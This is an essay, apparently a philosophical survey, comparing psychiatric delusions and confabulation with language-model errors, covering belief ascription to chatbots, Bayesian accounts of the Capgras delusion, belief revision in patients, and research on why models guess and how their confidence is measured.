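In their preprint *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry reject describing chatbots with words such as "hallucinate", "confabulate" and "bullshit". These words imply that someone perceives, remembers or has an attitude to the truth. If a model does none of these things, the words will mislead users about what sort of thing it is. On this view, it is better to say only that the chatbot made a mistake.

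Calling false statements "mistakes" is sensible on a warning label but less helpful for explaining them, because the word covers both a birthplace picked almost at random and an out-of-date fact that the model repeats. These errors need different remedies, though one could describe the difference without mental terms, for example by reporting how often the model gives the same answer when asked again.

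The advice also assumes that the mental terms are wrong. Many people support this by saying that a model just multiplies matrices or predicts the next token. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that we can explain human behaviour by describing nerve cells, but few people conclude that humans have no beliefs. Anyone who concludes this about models needs to say why the two cases differ. Grzankowski and colleagues would allow us to ascribe knowledge and belief to models, because these can be understood in an undemanding way, but would be much more cautious about consciousness.

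### The missing background of ordinary beliefs

Delusions normally stand out against a background of ordinary beliefs. Most of DS's beliefs were ordinary, so his doctors could pick out the one about his father as the problem. Some researchers have proposed calling confident model errors "delusions", but it is disputed whether language models have any ordinary beliefs for a false one to stand out from.

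Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT Doesn't Think*, argue that if ChatGPT thinks, it is rational, but also that if it thinks, it is not rational. They conclude that it doesn't think. By "rational" they mean that most of its inferences are correct, in the sense that their premises entail or support their conclusions.

They defend the second premise by pointing out that ChatGPT learned from statistical patterns in text. If it had beliefs to reason from, those beliefs would be about words, and the fact that "France" often follows "Paris is in" doesn't imply that Paris is in France. They defend the first premise by imagining someone who never responds correctly to evidence. In their view, it would be better to say that such an individual doesn't think than to say that it thinks and always gets it wrong.

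In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reject the first premise because a bad inference is still an inference, and making inferences is a way of thinking. When a student makes an incorrect inference in her maths homework, her teacher doesn't conclude that she made no inference. So if a model were irrational, it would be thinking.

That is true but doesn't fully answer the point. The teacher knows that the student is making inferences partly because many of them are right. If nothing the student wrote followed from anything else, the teacher would have little reason to call it reasoning. Delusions don't refute Stoljar and Zhang either, because their view only requires a thinker to be mostly rational, and a person with a monothematic delusion usually is.

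Their second premise seems more doubtful. If a model that plays Othello represents the board, and not just the notation for the moves, it has something other than words to reason from.

Gottlieb and colleagues suggest, more radically, that if models think at all, they think only by association. If you were once sick after eating a certain dish, its smell may still make you feel ill, even after you learn that the dish was not to blame. Reasons do not break an association, but it fades if you repeatedly meet one thing without the other (*extinction*), or changes if you connect it with something of the opposite value (*counterconditioning*). They argue that if only these methods can change how someone moves from one thought to another, the movement is probably associative.

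They think this is true of models. Suppose developers train a model only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", so that it always follows "sleep" with "furiously". If they then train it on all of Wikipedia, the habit will fade, which is an example of extinction. It is counterconditioning when people give rude replies low ratings and the model stops producing them.

If you tell a chatbot that Baltimore is not in Texas, it may well change its answer, which looks like a response to a reason. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a model's beliefs, if it has any, depend on its weights, which do not change during a conversation. On their view, the chatbot can't have come to believe what you said, so it can't be acting on it as a reason.

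If they are right, a model's statements are neither rational nor irrational, and none of them is delusional, because a delusion is a failure to respond properly to evidence by someone who can respond to it in other matters. But their argument about conversation depends on locating all of a model's beliefs in its weights. What you tell a chatbot stays in its context and can affect everything it writes afterwards, which is much of what we expect of a belief, even a short-lived one. They also grant that models can learn from examples in a conversation, and that this does not look much like association. For example, given that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model may work out that 4 goes with 9.

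### Measuring conviction

Delusions also involve conviction, and it is hard to say how convinced a model is. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine three ways of measuring a model's confidence, with the example question of whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

A user can ask the model how confident it is, but the computer samples the reply from several possible ones, so the figure depends partly on chance.

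One can instead ask the question many times. If the model names Fincher 95 times out of 100, it seems more confident than if it names him 40 times and other directors the rest of the time. But the user can change these numbers through a setting called *temperature*, which affects how often less probable tokens are chosen. The model gives each possible token a score *x*. The computer raises *e* to the power *x/T*, where *T* is the temperature, and divides the result by the total for all tokens to get a probability. If there are only two possible answers, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73 per cent at a temperature of 1, 88 per cent at 0.5 and 62 per cent at 2, although the model's weights are the same throughout. Keeling and Street think one could reasonably use the temperature from training, but nobody has shown that the spread of answers then reliably reflects the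 model's confidence.

The third method is to read the probabilities directly. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 75 per cent, perhaps it is 75 per cent confident. But it could also have answered "sure" or "absolutely", so we should add the probabilities of those words. Some of the remaining probability will belong to irrelevant words, so we might divide the total for words that mean yes by the total for words that mean yes or no. That leaves out "probably" and "perhaps", which also express an attitude to the question, and there is no obvious way to combine a 70 per cent chance of "Yes" with a 12 per cent chance of "probably". Rewording the question can also change all these figures.

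Keeling and Street conclude that models plausibly have degrees of confidence, but that the evidence is inconclusive and measurements of that confidence may not track it. Doctors also rely on what patients say about their conviction, but they can compare it with how patients live, such as whether someone has moved house several times to escape persecutors. Experiments are beginning to check models in a similar way, by comparing their stated beliefs with their choices.

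None of this shows that models lack a background of beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues warn against concluding too much from isolated failures. Models have had trouble counting the letter *r* in "strawberry", largely because they receive the word in pieces such as "str", "aw" and "berry". People also fail in strange ways. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer two without noticing that the Ark was Noah's.

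Perhaps the best view is that models have something like a background in some areas and not in others. If a model gave the right capital for almost every country but named the wrong one for Australia in every conversation, its error would stand out much as a monothematic delusion does. An error about the novelist's birthplace would not stand out in this way if the model's other answers about minor novelists were just as unreliable.

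### What would hold the belief

When DS said that his father was an impostor, it was clear who was speaking. With a chatbot, the belief might belong to the trained model, the single conversation or the character. Gottlieb and colleagues write mostly about the trained model and call the issue very complicated.

Suppose a user persuades a chatbot that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and it repeats this for the rest of the conversation. In a new conversation with another user, it answers Canberra. If beliefs belong to the trained model and depend on its weights, which the first conversation did not change, the chatbot never believed that the capital was Sydney. It did believe this if beliefs belong to the conversation, in which case the two conversations count as separate believers.

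Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model's beliefs could change either during training, when its weights change, or within a conversation. They are reluctant to require stability across training, but think it may be reasonable to require some stability within a conversation.

If the character holds the belief, that belief can differ from what the model's weights encode. When a user asks a chatbot to play someone who thinks the earth is flat, the character believes it is flat, although the weights presumably still encode the ordinary facts about the earth.

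The choice of what counts as the believer affects how far a model can resemble a patient. Double bookkeeping happens within one person. A chatbot that contradicts itself across conversations is similarly inconsistent only if the same thing holds both views. Otherwise, the contradiction is like two people disagreeing. Similarly, a false claim that lasts for one long conversation has persisted if the believer is the conversation, but has barely persisted if the believer is the trained model.

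There may be no single right answer to whether a false statement should be ascribed to the trained model, the conversation or the character the chatbot is playing. When a model gives thousands of users the same false answer, it is natural to ascribe the error to the trained model. When a user has talked the model into the error, the conversation is a better candidate. When the chatbot was told to play a character, the natural choice is that character.

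### Chalmers on quasi-belief

The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested a way to discuss these cases without first deciding whether models believe anything. A system has a *quasi-belief* if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the corresponding belief. A chatbot that always says the novelist was born in Leeds, defends the claim and draws conclusions from it has the quasi-belief that she was born there. It may or may not have a real belief, and it need not be conscious. Schwitzgebel's belief\* is a similar notion, though he describes the required behaviour in more detail.

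The term "delusional state" leaves a similar question open about patients, but it is not equivalent to "quasi-belief". The man who lives contentedly with a supposed impostor has a delusional state, but it is doubtful whether he has a quasi-belief that she is an impostor, because most of his behaviour suggests that he thinks she is his wife.

Quasi-belief leaves some difficulties. We still have to decide whose behaviour to interpret, and a chatbot that names a different town each time it is asked has no quasi-belief about the novelist's birthplace. The term also doesn't distinguish belief from sustained pretence. A chatbot that plays a flat-earther consistently enough has the quasi-belief that the earth is flat, at least until the user ends the role-play.

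## Whether delusions and model errors arise in similar ways

Chalmers's notion of a quasi-belief depends only on behaviour, so it applies to a chatbot that insists on Leeds, whatever the cause. For other questions, the cause matters. Miyazono thinks a delusion is a belief because of the mechanisms that produce it, and preventing false statements requires knowing what causes them. Psychologists have detailed theories of how some delusions arise, above all the Capgras delusion, and computer scientists have recently offered explanations of why models make things up.

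### A reasonable response to a strange experience

When you see someone you know well, you recognise the face, and your autonomic nervous system, which controls sweating and heart rate, becomes more active. Researchers can measure this because sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better. Familiar faces normally produce a much larger response than strangers' faces. *Abductive inference and delusional belief* (Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton, 2010) reports that four studies, including Hirstein and Ramachandran's study of DS, have found no such difference in people with the Capgras delusion.

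Bongiorno and Parrott, in *Delusions and Empiricism*, describe Ellis and Young's influential 1990 model, in which the brain processes faces along two pathways, one that identifies the person and one that produces the emotional response. If an injury damages only a man's emotional pathway, he will see a face that looks exactly like his wife's but doesn't feel familiar.

The psychologist Brendan Maher thought such an experience was enough to explain a delusion. On his *one-factor theory*, the patient reasons as anyone else would, scientists included, but has a very odd experience to explain. Maher called delusional beliefs "rational, given the intensity of the experiences that they are adopted to explain".

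His followers disagree about what the experience is like. *Explanationists* think it is vague. The man feels that something is wrong with the woman in front of him, and he explains the feeling by supposing that she is an impostor. *Endorsement theorists* think he already experiences her as an impostor and believes what he experiences. Coltheart and colleagues doubt that the crucial event is an experience, since people aren't conscious of their autonomic nervous system's activity. They suggest that the brain registers the missing response and explains it unconsciously, and that the man first becomes aware of the thought that this isn't his wife. They therefore use the term "abnormal data" rather than abnormal experience. *On abductive inference and delusional belief* (Young, 2011) replies that conscious experience still has a role. If Coltheart and colleagues are right, the starting point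 of a delusion could in principle have a counterpart in a machine with no experiences.

### Why some patients do not become deluded

The main difficulty for Maher's account is that other people have the same abnormalities without the delusions. Patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobes, the lower middle part of the front of the brain, also fail to respond more strongly to familiar faces, but they correctly identify their husbands and wives. People with pure autonomic failure have no autonomic responses, but they don't conclude that they are dead. Many people with a paralysed left arm know that the arm is their own.

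*Two-factor theorists* conclude that the abnormality suggests the delusional idea and explains its content, but that the patient holds on to the idea only if he also has trouble evaluating it. Coltheart and colleagues suspect damage to the right frontal lobe, which is common in people with delusions. One of their examples, a woman called AR, said after a stroke that her paralysed left arm was her mother's. When doctors poured ice water into her left ear, a routine test of balance that also stimulates the right side of the brain, she acknowledged that the arm was hers. Two hours later the delusion was back. This suggests that her ability to reject the idea was weak but not lost, though she is only one patient.

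Defenders of the one-factor theory can reply that two patients with the same skin response may still have different experiences. Sullivan-Bissett, in *Unimpaired abduction to alien abduction*, also warns against defining delusions by how badly people reason about them, since this makes a reasoning fault look necessary before anyone has studied how people normally form beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recent defenders of the theory hold that people with delusions reason within the normal range. But if a patient's place within that range decides whether he becomes deluded, the one-factor and two-factor theories differ less than they first appear to.

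### When "impostor" beats "my wife"

Coltheart and colleagues use *Bayes' theorem*, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, to show how a sensible person might arrive at the idea of an impostor. For two competing hypotheses, the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *prior odds* are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of the other, before the new evidence. The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the evidence would be if the first hypothesis were true, divided by how probable it would be if the second were true. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the *posterior odds*, which take the evidence into account.

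Suppose the man starts with a probability of 1 in 100 that the woman who looks like his wife is a stranger, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. He then fails to respond to her face. Coltheart and colleagues suppose that this has a probability of 999 in 1,000 if she is a stranger but only 1 in 1,000 if she is his wife, which makes the likelihood ratio 999. The posterior odds are 999 to 99, or about 10 to 1, in favour of a stranger, which is a probability of 91 per cent. "Impostor" is more probable than "my wife" whenever the likelihood ratio is greater than the prior odds against an impostor, which here are 99 to 1.

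On this account the man has made no mistake so far. But he will soon get evidence that she is his wife. For example, his friends say she is, her ring has his wife's initials in it, and she knows things only his wife could know. Elsewhere in the paper, Coltheart and colleagues suppose that such evidence has a probability of 90 in 100 if she is his wife and 1 in 100 if she isn't. If we apply those figures here, the odds become about 9 to 1 that she is his wife. Coltheart and colleagues think that the ventromedial patients go through both steps, while Capgras patients stop after the first because they don't accept the new evidence. Many Capgras patients explain it away by pointing to differences between the "stranger" and the real wife, which they must have made up.

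The account also explains why the delusion is usually confined to one theme. Everyone has odd thoughts, but most of them pass, and even a weakened ability to revise beliefs can deal with them. The patient's normal response to his wife's face, however, is missing every time he sees her. The account may also explain why some delusions come and go. The patient may give in when his family argue with him, but the response is still missing after they stop, so the delusion can return.

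### McKay's objection

McKay (2012), in *Delusional Inference*, thinks this is a real advance but that the prior is far too high. If a man sees his wife once a day and thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance each time that she is a stranger, he expects an impostor more than three times a year. McKay tries a prior of 0.00027, or one impostor every ten years, which is still generous. With the same likelihoods, the probability that she is a stranger falls to 21 per cent, so a rational man would conclude that she is his wife.

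Coltheart and colleagues could answer that the missing response is stronger evidence than they supposed. To overcome McKay's low prior, the likelihood ratio would have to exceed about 3,700. McKay replies that evidence this strong may also outweigh what friends and family say, in which case the ventromedial patients should be deluded too. Coltheart and colleagues also admit that there is no evidence those patients ever thought their wives were strangers.

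His most serious objection concerns timing. If a patient can't revise his beliefs in response to new evidence, the missing response shouldn't change them either. The patient would have to lose the response, decide that his wife is a stranger, and then lose the ability to revise his beliefs before anyone could talk him out of it. It is hard to believe that a single stroke or head injury would produce this sequence.

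McKay therefore proposes, following Stone and Young, that these patients change their minds too readily. They have a *bias towards explanatory adequacy*, meaning they favour whichever hypothesis best fits the evidence and neglect how improbable it was beforehand. In his model, a bias of 0.02 moves each prior 2 per cent of the way towards an even split. This barely affects the prior probability that she is his wife, but it raises the prior probability that she is a stranger from 0.00027 to about 0.01, close to the figure Coltheart and colleagues started from.

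| Account | Prior for a stranger | Prior after bias | Final probability of a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coltheart and colleagues | 0.01 | No bias | 91% |
| McKay's lower prior | 0.00027 | No bias | 21% |
| McKay's lower prior with a bias of 0.02 | 0.00027 | About 0.01 | 91% |

This solves the problem of timing, since the two abnormalities can occur in either order or together. It also doesn't require the ventromedial patients to have been deluded, even briefly. An experiment provides some independent support. People watched beads come out of one of two hidden jars, one mostly red and the other mostly yellow, and had to decide which jar it was. Nearly half of those with delusions decided after a single bead. But McKay points out that nobody told the participants how probable each jar was to begin with, so the experiment can't show that they neglected this information.

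McKay's proposal makes it harder to explain why the delusion is confined to one theme. With this bias, even an idea with a prior of one in a billion reaches a probability of about 91 per cent if it fits the evidence as well as the impostor idea does. Telepathy, for example, would explain very well why a friend rings just as you are thinking of her, so a patient with the bias should probably believe in telepathy too. McKay could reply that the bias is slight and that few coincidences are as striking or persistent as a wife who no longer feels familiar.

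Bayes' theorem also doesn't specify which hypotheses a person considers, and most people would never consider that someone they know is an impostor. Parrott, in *Bayesian Models, Delusional Beliefs, and Epistemic Possibilities*, proposes that people with the Capgras delusion think more things are possible, given what is known, than other people do. This proposal would supplement either account.

McKay connects his bias with a third theory, based on *prediction errors*, the differences between what the brain expects and what happens. Normally, these errors prompt us to learn. On this theory, the brains of people with delusions produce error signals when nothing important has happened, and the delusion is an attempt to make sense of them. In a brain-scanning study, people learned which foods caused allergic reactions and then saw cases that confirmed or contradicted what they had learned. In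 healthy people, part of the right prefrontal cortex responded more strongly to the contradictions. In patients with delusions, the two responses did not differ significantly, and the contrast was weakest in those with the most severe delusions. Many supporters of the theory think this single fault can explain delusions without the two factors. McKay keeps both factors and suggests that an excess of error signals causes the bias.

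### How confabulation arises

Clinical confabulation has a similarly structured explanation. People who confabulate usually have frontal damage as well as memory loss, and a common explanation is that they have lost the ability to check what comes to mind. Memory loss alone is not enough to cause confabulation, since many people with severe amnesia, when asked what they did yesterday, say they can't remember.

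An amnesic patient in hospital, asked what he did yesterday, may say he went to the office. He can't remember yesterday, and something else comes to mind, perhaps one of the many days when he did go to the office. Healthy people sometimes recall the wrong memory too, but they usually notice that it is from another time or conflicts with where they are now. If the patient doesn't notice, he will report the day at the office as he would any other memory.

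He differs from the Capgras patient in where the content of his error comes from. The Capgras patient's missing response to a face suggests an impostor, but a gap in memory doesn't suggest any particular answer, so he fills it from habit or general knowledge.

### Why models guess

A language model that supplies a birthplace also fills a gap. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala argue that some errors of this kind are unavoidable, even if the training text contains no falsehoods. Their result applies to arbitrary facts, such as a novelist's birthplace, which nobody could work out from the rest of the text. It concerns models that have been trained on text but not yet turned into assistants, and it assumes that they are *calibrated*, which roughly means that their probabilities match how often things occur.

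The argument uses a statistical rule of thumb that the share of items appearing only once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If one in five of the birthplaces mentioned in the training text appears there only once, about one in five of the birthplaces in further text of the same kind will be new to the model. A calibrated model produces statements about birthplaces in much the same proportions as that text. It will therefore be guessing about a fifth of the time, and most of its guesses will be wrong.

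*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) generalises this by connecting producing true statements with recognising them. We can use a language model to sort statements into true and false by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that hardly ever produced falsehoods would therefore be good at sorting. So when the training text doesn't contain enough information to sort the statements, the model will produce some false ones.

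This would matter little if the finished chatbot answered "I don't know" when it was unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that it guesses instead because of the tests developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right about the novelist's birthplace scores 0.1 points on average if it guesses and nothing if it answers "I don't know", so guessing never lowers its expected score. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight of the most cited tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. It adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones.

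Kalai and colleagues recommend changing how the existing tests are marked. In a talk about the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala proposed one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know" and a deduction for an error. If the deduction is one point, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. If it is three points, the threshold rises to 75 per cent.

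Vempala described the work as entirely theoretical. It shows why optimizing a model for high scores would favor guessing, but not how much of the guessing in any actual model comes from this. The argument about birthplaces also doesn't show that false statements are inevitable in a finished chatbot, which can give up calibration and decline to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which announced the paper, claimed that GPT-5 had significantly fewer hallucinations. This fits the theory, but a company's claim about its own product is not strong evidence.

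*Language Without Propositions* (2026) argues instead that models make things up because they represent meaning at the level of tokens, whereas only whole sentences or propositions can be true or false. If so, no change in marking would remove the cause. This argument seems too strong. Herrmann and Levinstein found serious faults in the probes that researchers have used to look for representations of truth, but those faults do not show that models lack such representations.

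### Recognising an unfamiliar name

Researchers have begun to find out what happens inside a model when it says that it doesn't know. In 2025 Anthropic published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models at the time. According to *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, the model tended by default to decline to answer, and internal features that represent a "known entity" suppressed that tendency. When the user asks about a famous novelist, these features activate and the model answers. When the name is obscure, they should stay inactive and the model should say that it doesn't know. Anthropic suggested that models often hallucinate when these features suppress the default at the wrong time.

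Ferrando and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a similar mechanism in Google's small Gemma models. By changing the internal activity involved, they could make a model refuse to answer questions about familiar people and things, or invent facts about unfamiliar ones when it would otherwise have refused. They found the mechanism in the version of the model that had not yet been trained as an assistant, so later training seems to have put it to a new use.

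However, a model can recognise a name without being able to answer a question about it correctly. Its training data may include the novelist's name in a hundred lists of prize nominees but never mention where she was born. In the study of Gemma 2 2B, for example, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when answering in Arabic, yet the researchers could still steer it by changing the signal for familiarity. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tests four Polish models for signs of familiarity with athletes, cities, writers and musicians before they produce any of an answer, and separately tests whether those signs indicate that the answer will be reliable.

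If a model decides whether to answer by checking whether a name is familiar, then better marking of its answers and a better understanding of this mechanism complement each other, because marking affects how readily the model answers and the familiarity signal affects whether it does so in the right cases.

### Comparing the causes

On the standard account, a model asked about a minor novelist has too little information, but nothing strange happens to it. It therefore resembles the amnesic patient more than it resembles DS.

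The closest counterpart to an abnormal signal in a language model would be a "known entity" feature that responds to an unfamiliar name. This is more like the Frégoli delusion than the Capgras delusion. People with the Frégoli delusion think that people they know are following them in disguise, and one speculative explanation is that strangers' faces produce the response that only familiar faces should. On that account, the patient's belief about his pursuers explains the feeling, whereas the model forms no explanation and answers when it should have declined.

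Patients who confabulate and language models are most alike in failing to withhold plausible guesses. The patients could once hold back such guesses but lost this ability through brain damage. A model trained only to continue text has learned little that would make it decline to answer. It learns to decline mostly in later training, and tests may then partly undo this.

McKay's bias fits models less well. His patient gives too little weight to what is usually true, whereas a model that guesses a birthplace has almost nothing else to go on. Chacón Sartori suggests a closer parallel, in which models may learn to prefer explanations that people find elegant to those that are probably true, because training rewards text that people find compelling. This may well happen, but his experiments tested whether the explanations were correct, not whether they were elegant. McKay's bias also concerns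 how well an explanation fits the evidence, and an elegant explanation need not fit it especially well.

### Whether origins make a state a belief

Miyazono's view requires that delusions come from the mechanisms that produce beliefs, and the two-factor theory does not establish this. The theory describes the patient as weighing evidence for and against a hypothesis, but Coltheart and colleagues and McKay assume from the start that delusions are beliefs. Currie could accept all the findings about skin responses without giving up his own view.

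Language models have no evolutionary history, but one could extend his account by saying that a mechanism in a model has the function that training selected it for. The two explanations of model hallucination then have different implications. If Kalai and colleagues are right, many false statements arise from mechanisms that are working as training shaped them, so nothing has malfunctioned. In that case, the statement about Leeds might be an ordinary false belief or no belief at all, but not a malfunctioning belief.

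A fault in the signal for familiar names is a malfunction, but it affects whether the model answers and not what it takes to be true. Similarly, someone in a pub quiz may shout "Leeds" because she overestimates how much she knows about novelists. Her misjudgement explains why she spoke, but she may or may not have believed her answer.

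## Whether the false claim gives way to evidence

Suppose someone shows the quiz player a birth certificate that gives the novelist's birthplace as Bristol. If she had believed it was Leeds, we would expect her to change her mind. People with delusions are notorious for not doing this, but many respond to evidence to some extent, and a few seem to give up their delusions because of it. Language models also keep making some false claims despite contrary evidence, but they drop true ones too when a user pushes back.

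### How patients revise their judgments

Woodward and colleagues (2006), in *The contribution of a cognitive bias against disconfirmatory evidence (BADE) to delusions*, tested whether people with delusions are slower than others to abandon a wrong idea, even one unrelated to their delusions. They recruited 52 patients with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder, 36 of whom were acutely delusional, and 24 healthy people. Each person saw a picture, rated the plausibility of four written interpretations of it, and then adjusted the ratings as more pictures supplied the background. Two interpretations seemed reasonable at first but turned out to be implausible, one seemed implausible at first but turned out to be reasonable, and one was implausible throughout. Patients with delusions gave less weight to the evidence against an interpretation than patients without delusions did, and the patients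 as a whole gave it less weight than the healthy people did. Patients with and without delusions were also more willing than the healthy people to accept implausible interpretations.

Moritz and Woodward, in *A generalized bias against disconfirmatory evidence in schizophrenia*, also used material unrelated to delusions. They compared 34 patients with schizophrenia with 26 healthy people and 46 people with other psychiatric conditions. In an example of the task given in *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a drawing of a mermaid appears piece by piece and at first could equally be a fish or a seal. As the mermaid emerged, the patients with schizophrenia lowered their ratings for "fish" less than the others did.

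This bias is probably real, but not very strong. Woodward later acknowledged that small samples and the scoring method may have made the early results less reliable. *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics*, a review of earlier reviews, reports a medium-sized link between inflexible beliefs and the severity of delusions, and a somewhat stronger one between inflexible beliefs and conviction. Part of the link with conviction may come from how researchers measure flexibility. According to *Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions*, one method examines how patients reason about the delusion itself, including whether they can consider that they might be mistaken, and a patient who is completely convinced will say no. The picture tests avoid this problem.

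The bias also doesn't seem to come from a lack of interest in evidence. Zhao, Deng and Cannon (2024), in *Impaired belief revision yet intact information seeking in positive schizotypy*, studied people with varying degrees of positive schizotypy, a tendency towards unusual beliefs and experiences. Participants could skip the later, clearer pictures in each series. Those with more of the trait revised their interpretations less but were just as willing to look at the clearer pictures.

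### Patients who gave up their delusions

LU, the young woman who said she was dead, also changed her mind. An examiner asked whether she had ever seen a dead person and how she had known the person was dead. LU had seen her grandmother's body, and had known because the eyes were closed and the body didn't move. She acknowledged that dead people do not usually move and talk, as she was doing, and became less certain that she was dead. Within a week the delusion seemed to have gone. The philosopher Carolina Flores, who quotes the case report in *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness* (2021), takes this as a clear example of a patient responding to evidence. Flores may be right, but LU was in hospital with a brain disease, and the delusion might have gone away that week anyway.

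Flores also quotes a patient who recovered from the Capgras delusion. The patient had noticed that the supposed impostor could talk about things that had happened 40 years ago, and reasoned that Mary couldn't suddenly have disappeared from the room. "And then I worked it out," the patient said. Coltheart and colleagues hold that people with the Capgras delusion fail to accept this kind of evidence. Robert Chapman, who had persecutory delusions, treated himself in a similar way. He listed all the rational alternatives he could think of and asked of each suspicion whether he had actually seen the thing or only a "sign" of it.

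Cognitive behavioural therapy does this more systematically. A therapist first wins the patient's trust, then helps the patient collect evidence about the delusion and consider other explanations. According to Flores, recent reviews of trials agree that therapy aimed specifically at delusions and hallucinations reduces conviction, but most effects are small to medium and some patients don't respond at all. If a direct challenge makes a patient defensive, the therapist may teach the patient to recognise common errors of reasoning without mentioning the delusion.

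The success of therapy does not prove that evidence is what helps. Patients' conviction can vary within a day, and one study of people with schizophrenia found that it tends to be lower when they have been with other people. Flores suggests that other people supply evidence against the delusion. But company might also calm a frightened person, as might an hour a week with a sympathetic therapist.

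### Flores on blocked capacities

Flores argues that people with delusions have the *capacity* to respond rationally to evidence, but that something usually blocks it. Someone who can run ten kilometres in 40 minutes doesn't do so on every run, but she would if she were rested, uninjured and trying hard. Flores likewise thinks a patient has this capacity if he would respond rationally to evidence in suitable conditions, even if those conditions rarely occur.

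Flores names three things that can block patients' capacity to respond to evidence. First, the strange experience behind a delusion may keep returning. One stroke patient accepted that his left side was paralysed, but he still sometimes felt that he could get up and walk, and had to tell himself "no I can't". Second, patients have motives for keeping a delusion. It may explain a bewildering experience, and giving it up means admitting that something has gone badly wrong with their mind. Third, patients can have biases such as the one Woodward and colleagues found. Flores suggests that because patients find more explanations plausible, they can more easily explain away any given piece of evidence. She adds that patients in these experiments do revise their judgments, but not enough.

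Flores also finds signs of the capacity to respond to evidence in patients who don't change their minds. A woman called JK said she was dead. When her doctors asked whether she could feel her heart beating, she said she could, but that this couldn't be evidence that she was alive, since she was dead. She agreed that the doctors wouldn't feel their own hearts if they were dead, but said her case was unique. Flores points out that JK was trying to reconcile the evidence with her belief, much as ordinary people do when evidence threatens a belief they cherish. This is fairly weak support, as Flores partly concedes, because JK used her ingenuity only to keep the delusion.

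Flores has a better argument from patients who avoid evidence. The writer Esmé Weijun Wang, who also had the Cotard delusion, describes avoiding evidence that she was alive. If that evidence could not have changed her mind, it is hard to see why she avoided it. Andy Egan suggested to Flores that such patients might be avoiding proof of their own insensitivity to evidence. Flores finds this too complicated, but Wang's statement that the evidence "pointed to my insanity" gives Egan's suggestion some support.

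If Flores is right, two familiar arguments fail because both assume that delusions don't respond to evidence. Some non-doxasticists argue that beliefs do respond to evidence, so delusions are not beliefs. Bortolotti and other doxasticists argue that delusions are beliefs, so belief doesn't require responding to evidence. Flores can reject the shared assumption and hold both that delusions are beliefs and that belief requires the capacity to respond to evidence.

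Noordhof replies that a runner whose injury always stops her after a mile can't currently run two. This reply is strongest for patients with lasting brain damage. AR, for example, acknowledged her paralysed arm as her own only for about two hours after the ice-water test. The water may have removed an obstacle to a capacity she had all along, as Flores would presumably say, or it may have briefly restored a capacity she had lost. I find it hard to think of an observation that would decide between these explanations. Flores's view is more convincing for patients whose conviction rises and falls without such a drastic intervention.

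The evidence from recovered patients counts most heavily against Berrios's view that delusions are empty forms of words, since remembering what a dead grandmother looked like couldn't make anyone less certain of an empty form of words. It is also awkward for Frankish's suggestion that some patients adopt a delusion to meet an emotional need, because evidence alone wouldn't remove the need. Currie can reply more easily, since a patient who mistakes an imagining for a belief might discover the mistake by thinking about the evidence. Still, when a patient says she has worked out that the woman is Mary after all, the simplest explanation is that she used to believe otherwise.

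This helps doxasticists only a little, because Flores holds that the capacity to respond to evidence is necessary for belief but not sufficient. She allows that delusions might fail to be beliefs for other reasons, such as their weak connection with action.

### Errors that change when one asks again

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar and colleagues introduced a way of detecting errors that change when someone asks again. They put the same question to a model several times and group the answers by meaning, so that "Leeds" and "She was born in Leeds" count as one answer. If a share *p* of the answers falls into each group, the *semantic entropy* is

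−Σ *p* log *p*

where the sum runs over the groups. Suppose a chatbot answers ten times where the novelist was born. If it says Leeds every time, the entropy is 0. If it says Leeds four times, Bristol three times and York three times, the entropy is about 1.09, using natural logarithms. Ten different towns would give about 2.30.

High entropy suggests that the model is guessing. Farquhar and colleagues call errors that come from guessing "confabulations". Their method doesn't aim to catch errors that a model makes consistently, for example because its training text was wrong. If a chatbot answers "Leeds" ten times out of ten, its answers have the same entropy whether or not Leeds is correct.

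Stable errors are the better candidates for comparison with delusions, but we also need to know what happens when such an error meets evidence.

### Confident errors as "delusions"

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, apply the psychiatric term to errors that a model makes with unusual confidence. For each set of questions, they average the model's confidence in its correct answers. A wrong answer is a "delusion" if the model's confidence in it exceeds that average, and an ordinary hallucination otherwise. If the average is 80 per cent, for example, a wrong answer given with 85 per cent confidence is a delusion.

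They measured confidence in the three ways that Keeling and Street discuss: from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, from how often repeated answers agree, and by asking the model. When they asked the model, they either requested a percentage or asked whether the answer was true and used the probability of "True". The models came from the Qwen2.5, Llama and Mistral families, which are old by 2026 standards. The questions were trivia questions from TriviaQA and questions people had typed into Google, from Natural Questions. The table gives the share of each model's wrong answers on TriviaQA that counted as delusions.

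| Measure of confidence | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 20.8% | 23.4% | 31.7% |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 32.1% | 41.9% | 17.1% |
| Probability of "True" | 48.6% | 71.9% | 42.5% |
| Percentage stated with the answer | 77.8% | 29.8% | 91.8% |
| Percentage stated afterwards | 76.7% | 28.1% | 92.0% |

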